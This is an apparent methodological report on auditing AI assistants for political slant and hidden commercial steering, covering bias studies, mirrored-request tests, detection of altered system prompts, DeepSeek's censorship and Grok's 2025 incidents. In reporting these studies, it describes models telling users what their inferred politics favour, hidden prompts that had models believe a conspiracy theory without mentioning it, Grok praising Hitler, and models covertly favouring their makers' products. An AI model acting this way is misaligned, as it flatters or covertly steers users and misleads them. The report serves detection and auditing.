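Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured models' political slant by public perception. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and asked 10,007 Americans to judge the answers in anonymous head-to-head comparisons. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises the resulting 180,126 judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant they perceived.

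The survey measures perceived slant relative to the midpoint of American voters in 2025, and other countries have different midpoints. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that compared about 148,000 texts, written by six models on 107 Swedish political issues, with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. Five models usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen used a Danish candidate test and found models in the centre or to the left of it. Chen and Elderson Nosti's *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' votes on proposals with those of real parties. This method bases the midpoint on how politicians voted, but the midpoint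 moves whenever voters elect a new parliament.

The result also depends heavily on how the auditor asks. In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put questions from the Westwood study to several models through their APIs and limited each answer to 30 words. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, removed the restrictions one after another. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

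| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's original result | 80.0% | 43.3% | 36.7 |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% | 45.3 |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% | 24.7 |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% | 15.8 |

The fringe questions included whether the US should conquer new territory for resources, which few Republicans support either. Dropping them seems fair, but mentioning both sides is a low standard for balance. In the replication, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's remaining answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning argument, compared with 29.5% of Claude's.

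These figures are more useful for comparing models than for summarizing ChatGPT's slant in a single number. GPT-5.5 was to the left of Claude under every set of conditions, but the size of the difference varied nearly threefold. An auditor can therefore be more confident in the direction of the difference than in its size.

Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide American voters. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. When the user began with "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to 14–43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. The models may already treat a bare survey question as coming from someone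 on the left. In a follow-up with 30 questions, 75% of the models' responses identified the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted to hear, even without an introduction.

An assistant and its reference model can give different answers because one adapts more to the user's stated politics. The six models were within 7 percentage points of one another when the user gave no political identity, but up to 29 points apart when the user was a conservative. It's therefore worth asking each question with several stated identities and reporting the gap for each.

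OpenAI's own evaluation uses a written standard of objectivity instead of a midpoint. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's models, graded the answers for five faults:

1. dismissing the user's view
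2. amplifying the user's view
3. presenting political opinions as the model's own
4. covering one side more fully than the other
5. refusing without a good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 being very biased. The worst-case scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that bias is about 30% lower in the GPT-5 models. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones.

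OpenAI tested its own models using questions and a standard it wrote, and the grader was one of the models being tested. It tested no competitors, so it's hard to know whether 0.107 is high or low. It also left out behaviour tied to web search, which seems to have mattered a lot in the Convovo study.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand responses concerned a contested political question, nearly 10% of those could be biased without contradicting the estimate.

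### Unequal treatment of mirrored requests

An auditor can measure skew without defining the political centre by making mirrored requests, such as asking for the best case for a Democratic health policy and then for a Republican one, and checking whether the assistant made the same effort on both. Anthropic's test contains 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

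Anthropic's test also measures the company's own models, but outsiders can check it more easily than OpenAI's because Anthropic published the questions and grading instructions. Anthropic reported that two rivals scored slightly higher than its own models. Claude ran with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so some of Claude's lead over GPT-5 could come from that prompt.

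When Anthropic also checked the grader, GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgements on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The model graders were more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since two models may overlook the same kind of slant. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

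A successor to Anthropic's test, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, looks for subtler differences. For *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired topics such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each. GPT-5.5 then compared the answers on 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. Higher scores mean more equal treatment. GPT-5.5 itself scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. These models are newer than those in Anthropic's test, but stricter criteria probably explain most of the drop from its scores above 90%.

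Because a model can look balanced by hedging everything it writes, Phan and colleagues also score helpfulness. They call this score "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages over individual answers. A model that helps one side fully and the other half as well gets 75%, the same as a model that helps both sides three-quarters as well as it could. Neither of their two scores shows which side benefited, so an auditor would need to report each side's results separately.

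### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant to write arguments for and against stricter regulation of AI companies. Judges who don't know which system wrote them score each argument from 0 to 10. The skew is the difference between the average scores:

$$d = \bar{s}_{\text{against}} - \bar{s}_{\text{for}}$$

A positive $d$ means that the system argues better against regulation. The auditor puts the same requests to three reference models, with these invented results:

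| System | Against regulation | For regulation | Skew $d$ | Assistant's skew minus reference's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 | |
| Reference with the same slant | 7.6 | 5.9 | +1.7 | 0.3 |
| Even-handed reference | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Reference with the opposite slant | 6.2 | 7.7 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

The assistant gave the same answers each time, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to 3.5 points. If the unsteered assistant would have had a skew of +0.5, steering accounts for 1.5 points. The reference with the same slant hides most of the steering, and the one with the opposite slant makes it look more than twice as large as it is.

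Comparing an assistant with even a perfectly balanced reference overstates the steering, because the assistant would not have been perfectly balanced without it. Balance is the right standard for checking whether users get a fair account of both sides, but not for measuring steering.

The auditor should therefore include references that lean in both directions and publish each one's skew alongside the assistant's. A finding is more convincing if the assistant is more skewed than the reference that leans the same way. In this example the assistant is more skewed, but only by 0.3 points, which could easily be noise.

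The two sides of a mirrored request are rarely equally easy to argue, and references also help correct for this. If the published evidence against a law is stronger, an honest assistant will write a better argument against it. A good reference will too, so subtracting its skew from the assistant's removes much of that effect.

### Change over time

A reference's constant slant cancels out when the auditor measures change in the assistant's skew, just as a constant bias towards a brand does. The auditor would therefore find the same rise with any of the three references above.

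Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, compare an assistant's answers with its own earlier ones. They adapted a test that Levin and colleagues designed to detect whether two services use different system prompts:

1. Write a few open-ended questions on a sensitive topic, and ask each one several times.
2. Ask them again later.
3. Convert every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Average the embeddings in each batch and measure how similar the two averages are.
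4. For each question, shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random into two batches, and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
5. Report a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffled splits are as dissimilar as the real batches.

If nothing has changed, the old and new answers are interchangeable, so shuffling them makes no difference. If the real batches differ from each other more than almost all the shuffled ones do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

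Kröger and Barkett tested the method by changing the system prompts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Across all experiments, it detected 444 of 454 biased prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. In one experiment, the hidden prompts had the model believe a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention this. The method detected 185 of these 186 prompts using questions about politics in general.

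The test is less useful for finding out what has changed. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can set it off, and companies often update their products for ordinary reasons. An auditor who runs it weekly can also expect two or three false alarms a year from chance alone. It works best as a cheap way to decide when to repeat the mirrored requests, which can show the direction of a change.

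Others track scores on political quizzes. Lott's website, Tracking AI, quizzes many models every day. Researchers at Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

### DeepSeek's app and its weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek runs its R1 model in its own app and also publishes the weights, so outsiders can see how much of its political censorship comes from the app. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor questions and answers in the official app. They interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and Taiwan's political status. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit using 646 sensitive topics, found a similar block in the API, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk"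 instead of an answer. People who run the downloaded weights elsewhere avoid these filters.

They don't avoid all the censorship, because DeepSeek also trained some of it into the model. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and found that its written reasoning stopped almost immediately in nearly every refusal.

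Two comparisons separate the parts. Let $r$ be the share of sensitive questions that a system refuses or evades:

$$r_{\text{app}} - r_{\text{other}} = (r_{\text{app}} - r_{\text{weights}}) + (r_{\text{weights}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

If the app refuses 90% of the questions, its downloaded weights refuse 60%, and a model from another company refuses 5% (invented figures), the app adds 30 percentage points and the weights account for 55. The 30 points don't include questions that both the filters and the model would have blocked. An auditor who compared the app only with its own weights would find the filters but miss the larger part of the censorship.

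The choice of reference model matters here too. *R1dacted* put the same 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, and V3 censored only 13.4% of them. This suggests that much of the censorship is specific to R1, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had selected questions that R1 censored. Other groups have edited R1's weights to remove its refusals while largely preserving its abilities, and these edited models could also serve as references.

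DeepSeek presumably censors these answers to satisfy the Chinese authorities. That motive is political, but a company that wants to stay in business in China also has a commercial reason to comply.

### Grok in May and July 2025

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt had violated the company's "core values". The altered prompt would have been an ideal test for Kröger and Barkett's method, but they note that xAI never published it.

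In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code outside the underlying model. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* instead says this happened because xAI deliberately neglected safety guidelines and users prompted the chatbot accordingly.

People noticed both episodes without a reference model. A user who asks about baseball and gets a reply about South Africa knows that something is wrong. But if the May change had affected only questions about South African land reform, users would have got a one-sided answer to a political question and had no way of knowing that Grok had answered differently the week before. Archived answers would have revealed the change, and a reference model could have helped to rule out the news as its cause.

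Subtler steering may be hard to recognise in Grok because tests of its political slant give different results. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Washington Post's test, but still gave wholly left-leaning ones more often. Grok 4.7 then chose Republicans in Convovo's study. Some of this variation may come from changes between versions, and some surely comes from differences between the tests. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) adds that Convovo's researchers found extra hidden instructions in some Grok requests, but this doesn't show that the instructions caused the slant.

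### When a viewpoint is worth money

An assistant that leans left or right isn't necessarily serving a company's commercial interests. The commercial motive is more obvious when the question concerns the company behind the assistant, such as a question about a law that would restrict it, a lawsuit against it or the merits of a rival. Answers about AI regulation that mostly discuss compliance costs could save an AI company far more money than product placement would earn.

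To separate this from ordinary politics, the auditor can ask about other industries too. Suppose the assistant's skew is +2.0 on regulating AI companies but only +0.4 on regulating banks, airlines and food producers. A general dislike of regulation would explain the 0.4 but not the other 1.6. If a reference scores +0.7 on AI and +0.3 on the other industries, some of the extra skew is probably normal for language models, and 1.2 points remain unexplained:

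$$(2.0 - 0.4) - (0.7 - 0.3) = 1.2$$

The same approach works for lawsuits if the auditor finds similar cases against different companies and asks the assistant for the strongest argument on each side. The assistant may not favor its owner. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a software company's test of four models, found that Grok was harsher on Elon Musk's companies than the other three models were.

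A general political slant can also have a commercial motive. The Brookings researchers worry about pressure on companies to make their chatbots more conservative to win favour with the US administration. A company that gave in to win a government contract would be steering commercially, but the slant might affect every political subject equally. Comparing the assistant's answers about AI with its answers about banks and airlines would then not reveal the steering, and the auditor would have to look for a change in the answers around the time of the contract.

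## Other explanations for a difference, and how to test them

When an assistant argues better against regulating AI companies than against regulating banks, its operator may have steered it. But language models also tend to favour their own makers without any sign that somebody told them to. This tendency is a *confound*, something other than commercial steering that would produce the same difference in argument quality. There are many other confounds, and for most of them an extra comparison can show roughly how much of the difference they explain.

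### Models that favour their own makers

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave GPT-4o the names of two AI models and a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "hate". The model had to write one of the names after each word. On the ChatGPT website, it matched its own name with good words and the rival's with bad ones in 90% of items when the rival was Claude, and in 98% when the rival was Gemini. Through the API, the figures were 51% and 53%, close to chance.

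The difference seems to come from one line in ChatGPT's system prompt, which reportedly begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The API leaves this line out. Without it, GPT-4o answered "Claude 2.0" when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was. Adding a line that said it was ChatGPT brought the preference back, to 91% against Claude and 94% against Gemini. When the line named a rival instead, GPT-4o matched its real name with the good words in fewer than 1% of items.

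The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of items when the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, but in only 10% when the prompt named a competitor instead. An instruction to be neutral hardly reduced the preference in the tests that included one.

If an auditor compares what ChatGPT says about OpenAI with the answers of an open model that has no system prompt, ChatGPT's identity line could create a gap on its own. The reference therefore needs a matching instruction saying that it is ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, all plausible references, also responded to such lines. A false identity doesn't always take full effect. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash still favoured Google over OpenAI in 44% of items when told it was ChatGPT. It's also worth running the reference with its true identity to see how strongly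 it favours its own maker.

Word lists probably exaggerate the effect on advice. GPT-4o only slightly favored the model it was identified as when it rated a proposal for security software on a seven-point scale. It gave the proposal 5.74 if the software ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When given the false identity of Gemini, it gave 5.60 for GPT and 5.88 for Gemini.

The bias can be much larger when models recommend AI assistants. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and its Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. A preference for the maker's products could therefore explain a large gap on AI assistants, but it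 is a less convincing explanation for a gap on browsers, and even less convincing for one on shoes.

An auditor can also keep the model's identity fixed and change the company in the question. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly less favourable when the company was Google.

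In another test, the user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs. It did so in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies. Asking a reference model the same pairs of questions would help show whether a difference reflects the company's general reputation rather than the tested model's bias toward its developer.

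If a reference with the same identity line favours OpenAI as much as ChatGPT does, the identity line could explain the gap without any steering. This doesn't fully clear the operator, which could know about the bias and keep it because it is useful.

### Famous brands

Companies that buy a lot of advertising are often already famous, so an assistant that favours famous brands may appear to favour advertisers. Monaco and colleagues measured this preference in 19,200 answers. They put 80 shopping questions to GPT, Gemini and Perplexity models ten times each, with search on and off, and with and without three descriptions of the buyer. With search on, the 20% of brands that people looked up most often on Google received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and links as the average brand.

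A reference model also prefers famous brands, but its preference may be weaker or stronger than the assistant's. The auditor can check this by measuring the gap between the two models for brands that are about as famous as Brand A and have no known deal with the operator. If Brand A's gap is 17 percentage points and five such brands have an average gap of 12, fame could account for most of Brand A's gap. The other 5 points are weak evidence of steering if the five brands' gaps range from 4 to 20.

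The choice of comparison brands depends on how fame is measured. Malthouse and colleagues found little evidence that a brand's prominence in recommendations followed conventional measures of popularity. It was more closely associated with search interest and online conversation, so matching brands on these is probably better than matching them on sales. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* suggests that clicks and other positive reactions from users can strengthen a model's preferences. A reference model with few users would have had much less of this feedback, so a difference between the models may remain even when the brands are well matched.

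Models don't always recommend the most famous brand. In Parikh's study, they typically named Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but recommended Brooks. In 26 of the 42 categories, the brand they picked after giving a recommendation differed from the one they first named, and it was often a specialist or niche brand. An assistant that keeps picking Brooks is therefore behaving like most other models. Because the answer can depend on whether the prompt says "name" or "recommend", the auditor has to use the same verb with every system.

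Parikh traced part of this shift to *preference training*, in which a model learns which of two answers is better. In two Olmo models and a related model called Tulu, this stage raised the probability of choosing the generally recommended brand over the famous one by 11 to 24 points. In the 260,000 pairs of answers used for Olmo, the better answer recommended one of the generally recommended brands in response to a matching request only three times. Ordinary training can therefore move brand recommendations considerably without anyone intending it. For that reason alone, a base model that hasn't been through this stage would be a poor reference.

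### Swapping the brand name

A *brand swap* changes the name on a product description and leaves everything else the same. Monaco and colleagues found a drop of 0.44 places when they put invented names on a page. Replacing only the product's name accounted for 0.14 places of the drop, and replacing the brand's name as well accounted for the other 0.30.

The page ranked 0.19 places higher with a little-known real brand than with an invented one, but a better-known brand had no significant advantage over a little-known one. Once the page is in the model's context, being known at all seems to matter more than being famous. Fame may matter more earlier, when the model selects which brands to consider.

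Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a more extreme effect when products were identical. They listed one real skincare brand with nine invented ones, all with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But they estimated that, in a choice between two products, the invented brand would win half the time if its rating were just 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. Tests on USB cables and batteries gave a similar pattern.

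The brand name therefore works mainly as a tie-breaker, but a better rating outweighs it more easily in some models than in others. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 83% and Claude Sonnet 22%. An auditor who used one of these models to check an assistant built on another could find a large gap without any steering.

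An auditor who swaps Brand A for an invented name will mostly measure familiarity, so a real rival of similar fame is a better choice. The test is whether A's name helps more in the assistant than in the reference:

$$\text{extra advantage} = (r_B - r_A)_{\text{assistant}} - (r_B - r_A)_{\text{reference}}$$

Here $r_A$ is a page's average rank under A's name and $r_B$ is its average rank under B's, where 1 is best. Suppose the assistant ranks the page 2.1 under A's name and 2.9 under B's, while the reference ranks it 2.6 and 2.8. Using A's name instead of B's moves the page up 0.8 places in the assistant's ranking and 0.2 in the reference's, so 0.6 places remain unexplained. Repeating the test on one of B's own pages helps cancel any advantage from wording that suits A better.

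A tougher version of the test gives the rival a clearly better product. In Chu and Hou's experiment, the models chose the real brand over a better invented one only 1.7–4.6% of the time. If an assistant recommended Brand A in 40% of such cases and the reference did so in 4%, fame would be a weak explanation for the difference. This version is probably the most useful for detecting steering that harms users, because it shows whether the assistant recommends a worse product.

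Each page needs to appear in every position equally often, since models also respond to the order of a list. Removing names doesn't always hide the brand. In Monaco and colleagues' study, the models could guess it from the remaining text 38% of the time. Brand swaps also miss steering that happens before the pages reach the model, such as when a search engine ranks a partner first.

### Web search

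An assistant may recommend different shoes from the reference model because it has read different pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions and replayed the questions through the companies' APIs to see what each search returned. Every page that ChatGPT cited came from its own search. Whether the search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the page's own features explained 2.8%.

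Search can also undo a famous brand's advantage. Chu and Hou built a simple search system that chose pages by how closely they matched the user's request. The real brand ranked near the bottom of ten products, so the model never recommended it when it received only the top five, but recommended it every time when it received all ten. Commercial search engines are more elaborate, but the test shows that a brand's recommendation rate can depend almost entirely on the search step, which users don't see.

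The auditor should first compare answers with search on and off, and record whether the model searched. With search on, GPT searched in 98% of Monaco and colleagues' calls and Gemini in 44%. In a small test by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 had search available but didn't use it in any of the 42 categories.

The second comparison gives both systems the same pages. An auditor can do this in both directions, with these invented rates for Brand A:

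| System | With the assistant's pages | With the reference's pages |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 62% | 51% |
| Reference | 56% | 45% |

The original gap was 62 − 45 = 17 points. Changing the pages accounts for 11 of them, and changing the system for the other 6. Real results will be less tidy, since one system may respond more strongly than the other to the same page. But the auditor would still have reason to investigate the search engine if the pages have a large effect, and the model or its instructions if the system does.

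Giving the reference model only the pages the assistant cited could bias this test. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's API retrieved an average of 37 pages per answer and cited about three. The cited pages may be the ones that best support the assistant's recommendation, so a reference model that reads only those will tend to agree with it. The auditor should provide as much of the full search result as possible.

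Some recommendations may not come from the pages. Chen and Koudas found no supporting page for 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions, but Monaco and colleagues found the brand's name in at least one source for 95.5% of GPT's mentions. The studies used different models and markets, and a brand's name appearing on a page doesn't prove that the model got it from there.

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) has the same problem. Its author is at Aiso, a company that tracks brands in AI answers. GPT mentioned a brand in 2.8% of answers when neither the brand's name nor its website appeared in the visible search data. The figure was 49.0% when the answer cited the brand's website but the search queries didn't name the brand. The website may have prompted the recommendation, or GPT may have cited it to support a choice it had already made.

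### Sellers' claims and publishers' licences

Sellers try to make their pages more attractive to assistants, which is called *generative engine optimisation*. If Brand A does this well, assistants may recommend it more often without the operator's help. Changes of style probably don't achieve much, though. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18.1% more citations, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages within the same website. Monaco and colleagues rewrote product pages in three ways without changing the facts, and the average gain was 0.02 places.

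New claims, however, can change which product is chosen. Chu and Hou added an invented clinical trial and dermatologists' approval to the description of an unknown skincare product. The product then beat the real brand in 73% of direct comparisons, about the same benefit as 0.17 extra stars. Appeals to scarcity, such as "limited batches", worked only 12% of the time.

Giving both systems the same pages doesn't fully remove this confound, because models differ in how much weight they give a seller's claims. With a more aggressive version of the claims, which named a university laboratory, a journal and an award, GPT chose the unknown product in 92.5% of comparisons and Claude chose it in 8.8%. An assistant could therefore favour Brand A because it gives the seller's claims more weight than the reference model does.

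To check this, the auditor can remove the claims from Brand A's page or add equivalent ones to its competitors' pages. When one unknown brand in a list of ten used the clinical claims, the well-known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%, but it recovered to 94% when all nine unknown brands used them. If Brand A's lead similarly disappears once every page makes comparable claims, the seller's marketing on its page is the likely cause. That explanation is less likely if the lead remains.

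Licensing deals with publishers are harder to classify. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and that OpenAI's partnership with Axel Springer makes content from Politico and Business Insider available in ChatGPT. Suppose a licensed publisher's reviewers like Brand A, and the assistant retrieves their review but the reference model doesn't. Brand A then benefits from the licensing deal, even though it wasn't part of the deal and nobody paid for its placement.

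An auditor can rerun the shared-pages test without the licensed publishers' pages and see how much the gap shrinks. A smaller gap would show that the publishers' content contributes to it, but not why the search engine selected that content. A contract that guaranteed prominent treatment for a publisher's product reviews would be closer to steering than one that only allowed access, but outsiders rarely see the terms.

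### Location, memory and model updates

**Location** affects which brands are available and their prices. It is harder to control through some APIs than through a website. OpenAI's API let Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues specify Amsterdam, while Gemini's had no such setting and could only infer the location from the internet connection. The auditor can repeat part of the audit from another country and name that country in the questions to both systems. If the assistant and the reference change in the same way, local availability is a good explanation. If only the assistant changes, its search engine may have better coverage of local shops, or the operator may have a partner in one country and not the other.

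The language of the question also affects which brand an assistant recommends, even when the products are the same. In Chu and Hou's tests with competing clinical claims, Claude recommended the well-known brand in 82% of English answers and 63% of Chinese ones.

**Personal memory** can make an assistant recommend Brand A because the user once mentioned owning its shoes. Even a few facts about the user can change which sources an assistant reads. When Monaco and colleagues gave GPT different three-sentence descriptions of a buyer, the overlap in sources between two answers fell from about 0.39 to 0.32 on the Jaccard index. To test for this, the auditor can ask the questions with memory off, then repeat them with memory on and give the reference model the same facts as text.

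The main audit is easier to interpret with memory off, but it may then miss steering that depends on memory. OpenAI already uses past chats to choose ads, so such steering is plausible. Betley and colleagues also suggest that a stored memory could trigger a model's bias towards a company, as their question about investing did.

**Model updates** can suddenly change brand recommendations, and they are hard to spot from a consumer website. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT which model was answering, it gave a name they could not verify. An API usually returns the model version with each answer, and the auditor should save that version.

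Some change is normal even without a known update. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* compared the brands each system named in different rounds of collection and found an average overlap of about 0.88 for OpenAI's and Google's systems, against 0.66 for Perplexity. These figures exclude questions where neither round produced any brands. Citations change much more. Chen and Koudas compared ChatGPT's citations in two fortnights ten weeks apart and found that the two periods shared only 14% of the variation between pages of the same website.

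Control questions about products that no known partner sells, and a few tasks unrelated to shopping, can help an auditor identify an update. If the assistant's answers to all of them change on the same day as its answers about running shoes, the company has probably changed the model or the search engine. If only the running-shoe answers change, an update is a less likely explanation. An operator could still introduce steering as part of a general update, so the control questions can't rule out steering on their own, and the auditor would also need to know when any advertising deal began.

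### New products, refusals and long answers

A reference model that never mentions Brand A may have a knowledge cutoff before the brand's launch, or it may have information about the brand but favor others. To distinguish these cases, Malthouse and colleagues gave models distinctive clues about brands the models had left out, and some of those brands then appeared in the answers. An auditor can describe the distinctive features of Brand A's shoes without naming the brand and check whether the reference model names it. If it doesn't, even with strong clues, the difference between the assistant and the reference may come from a gap in the reference's knowledge, and Brand A belongs in the separate analysis of newer products.

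**Refusals** and other answers without a recommendation can also produce a gap. In Parikh's study, 17% of replies to the follow-up question "Which one would you pick?" didn't commit to a brand. When he asked for a pick straight away, without requiring a single name, 58% of replies named no brand.

As with explicit picks, an assistant that makes recommendations more often than the reference will show a gap for every popular brand. The auditor should therefore report how often the assistant recommends Brand A, both as a share of all answers and as a share of answers that make a recommendation. The second figure alone could hide steering, because an assistant might recommend Brand A when it is the best choice but decline to answer when a competitor is better. The auditor can check for this by comparing refusal rates on questions that favour Brand A with those on questions that favour its competitors.

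**Answer length** can have a large effect. If 16 brands are equally suitable and the assistant names eight of them at random, each has a 50% chance of appearing. If the reference model names only four, the chance is 25%. Every brand is then 25 percentage points more likely to appear in the assistant's answer, and an auditor who looked only at Brand A could easily mistake this for favouritism.

There are three ways to correct for length, each with a drawback:

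- Count only the first three brands in each answer. This removes most of the difference but misses a sponsored product added in sixth place.
- Ask every system for exactly three brands. This makes the lists comparable but may change what the models recommend. When Parikh dropped an instruction to give only one name, the most common recommendation changed in 31% of categories.
- Divide Brand A's rate by the average rate of all brands in the same system, as Monaco and colleagues did. If Brand A appears in 60% of the assistant's answers and the average brand in 20%, its score is 3. It also scores 3 if the reference's rates are 30% and 10%. But a brand that already appears in most of the reference's answers has little room to rise, so the scores can understate steering towards a very popular one.

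If Brand A stands out on all three measures, answer length is unlikely to be the reason.

### Checklist

| Confound | Test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the maker | Give the reference the same identity line, and change the company named in the question | Whether the operator knows about the preference and keeps it |
| Fame | Compare Brand A's gap with those of equally famous brands | Differences in reputation that search interest doesn't capture |
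| Familiarity with a name | Swap Brand A with a real rival on the same page, then make the rival's product better | Steering that occurs before the page reaches the model |
| Ordinary preference training | Use several fully trained references and the same wording | What the assistant's own training rewarded |
| Web search | Turn search on and off, then exchange the two systems' pages | Why the search engine chose those pages |
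| Sellers' optimisation | Remove special claims or add similar ones to every page | Reviews and forum posts that the seller arranged elsewhere |
| Publishers' licences | Remove licensed publishers from the shared pages | The terms of the contracts |
| Location and language | Repeat the questions from another country and in another language | Partnerships in countries the auditor didn't test |
| Personal memory | Switch memory off, then give both systems the same personal facts | Steering based on a real user's long history |
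| Model updates | Ask control questions in every round and save version names | Steering introduced as part of a general update |
| Knowledge cutoff | Give clues to Brand A without naming it, and analyse new products separately | Steering towards products the reference doesn't know |
| Refusals | Report rates with and without refusals, and compare refusals by question | Whether a selective refusal has a commercial motive |
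| Answer length | Count the first three brands, ask for a fixed number, and divide by the average brand's rate | Sponsored products that appear only late in long answers |

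## Statistical tests and the number of answers needed

An auditor who has dealt with the other explanations still has to rule out chance, and the right test depends on what the auditor wants to know. The auditor compares whole texts to find out whether two systems differ at all, two percentages to find out whether they differ on Brand A, and four percentages to find out whether that difference has changed. The wrong test can produce a highly significant result that is irrelevant to steering.

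### Testing whether two systems are the same

The test that Gao and colleagues used to check rented Llama models works like this:

1. Choose some prompts and collect equally many answers from the host and from the published weights.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character. This count is the *kernel*, a measure of how similar two texts are.
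3. Average the kernel over pairs of reference answers, over pairs of host answers, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. Combine the three averages into one number, $D$.
5. Shuffle all the answers to each prompt, deal them into two new batches at random, and calculate $D$ again. Repeat this many times.
6. Conclude that the systems differ if the real $D$ is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

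In symbols, with $y_i$ for the character at position $i$ of answer $y$,

$$k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}, \qquad D = \bar{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{host,host}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{ref,host}}$$

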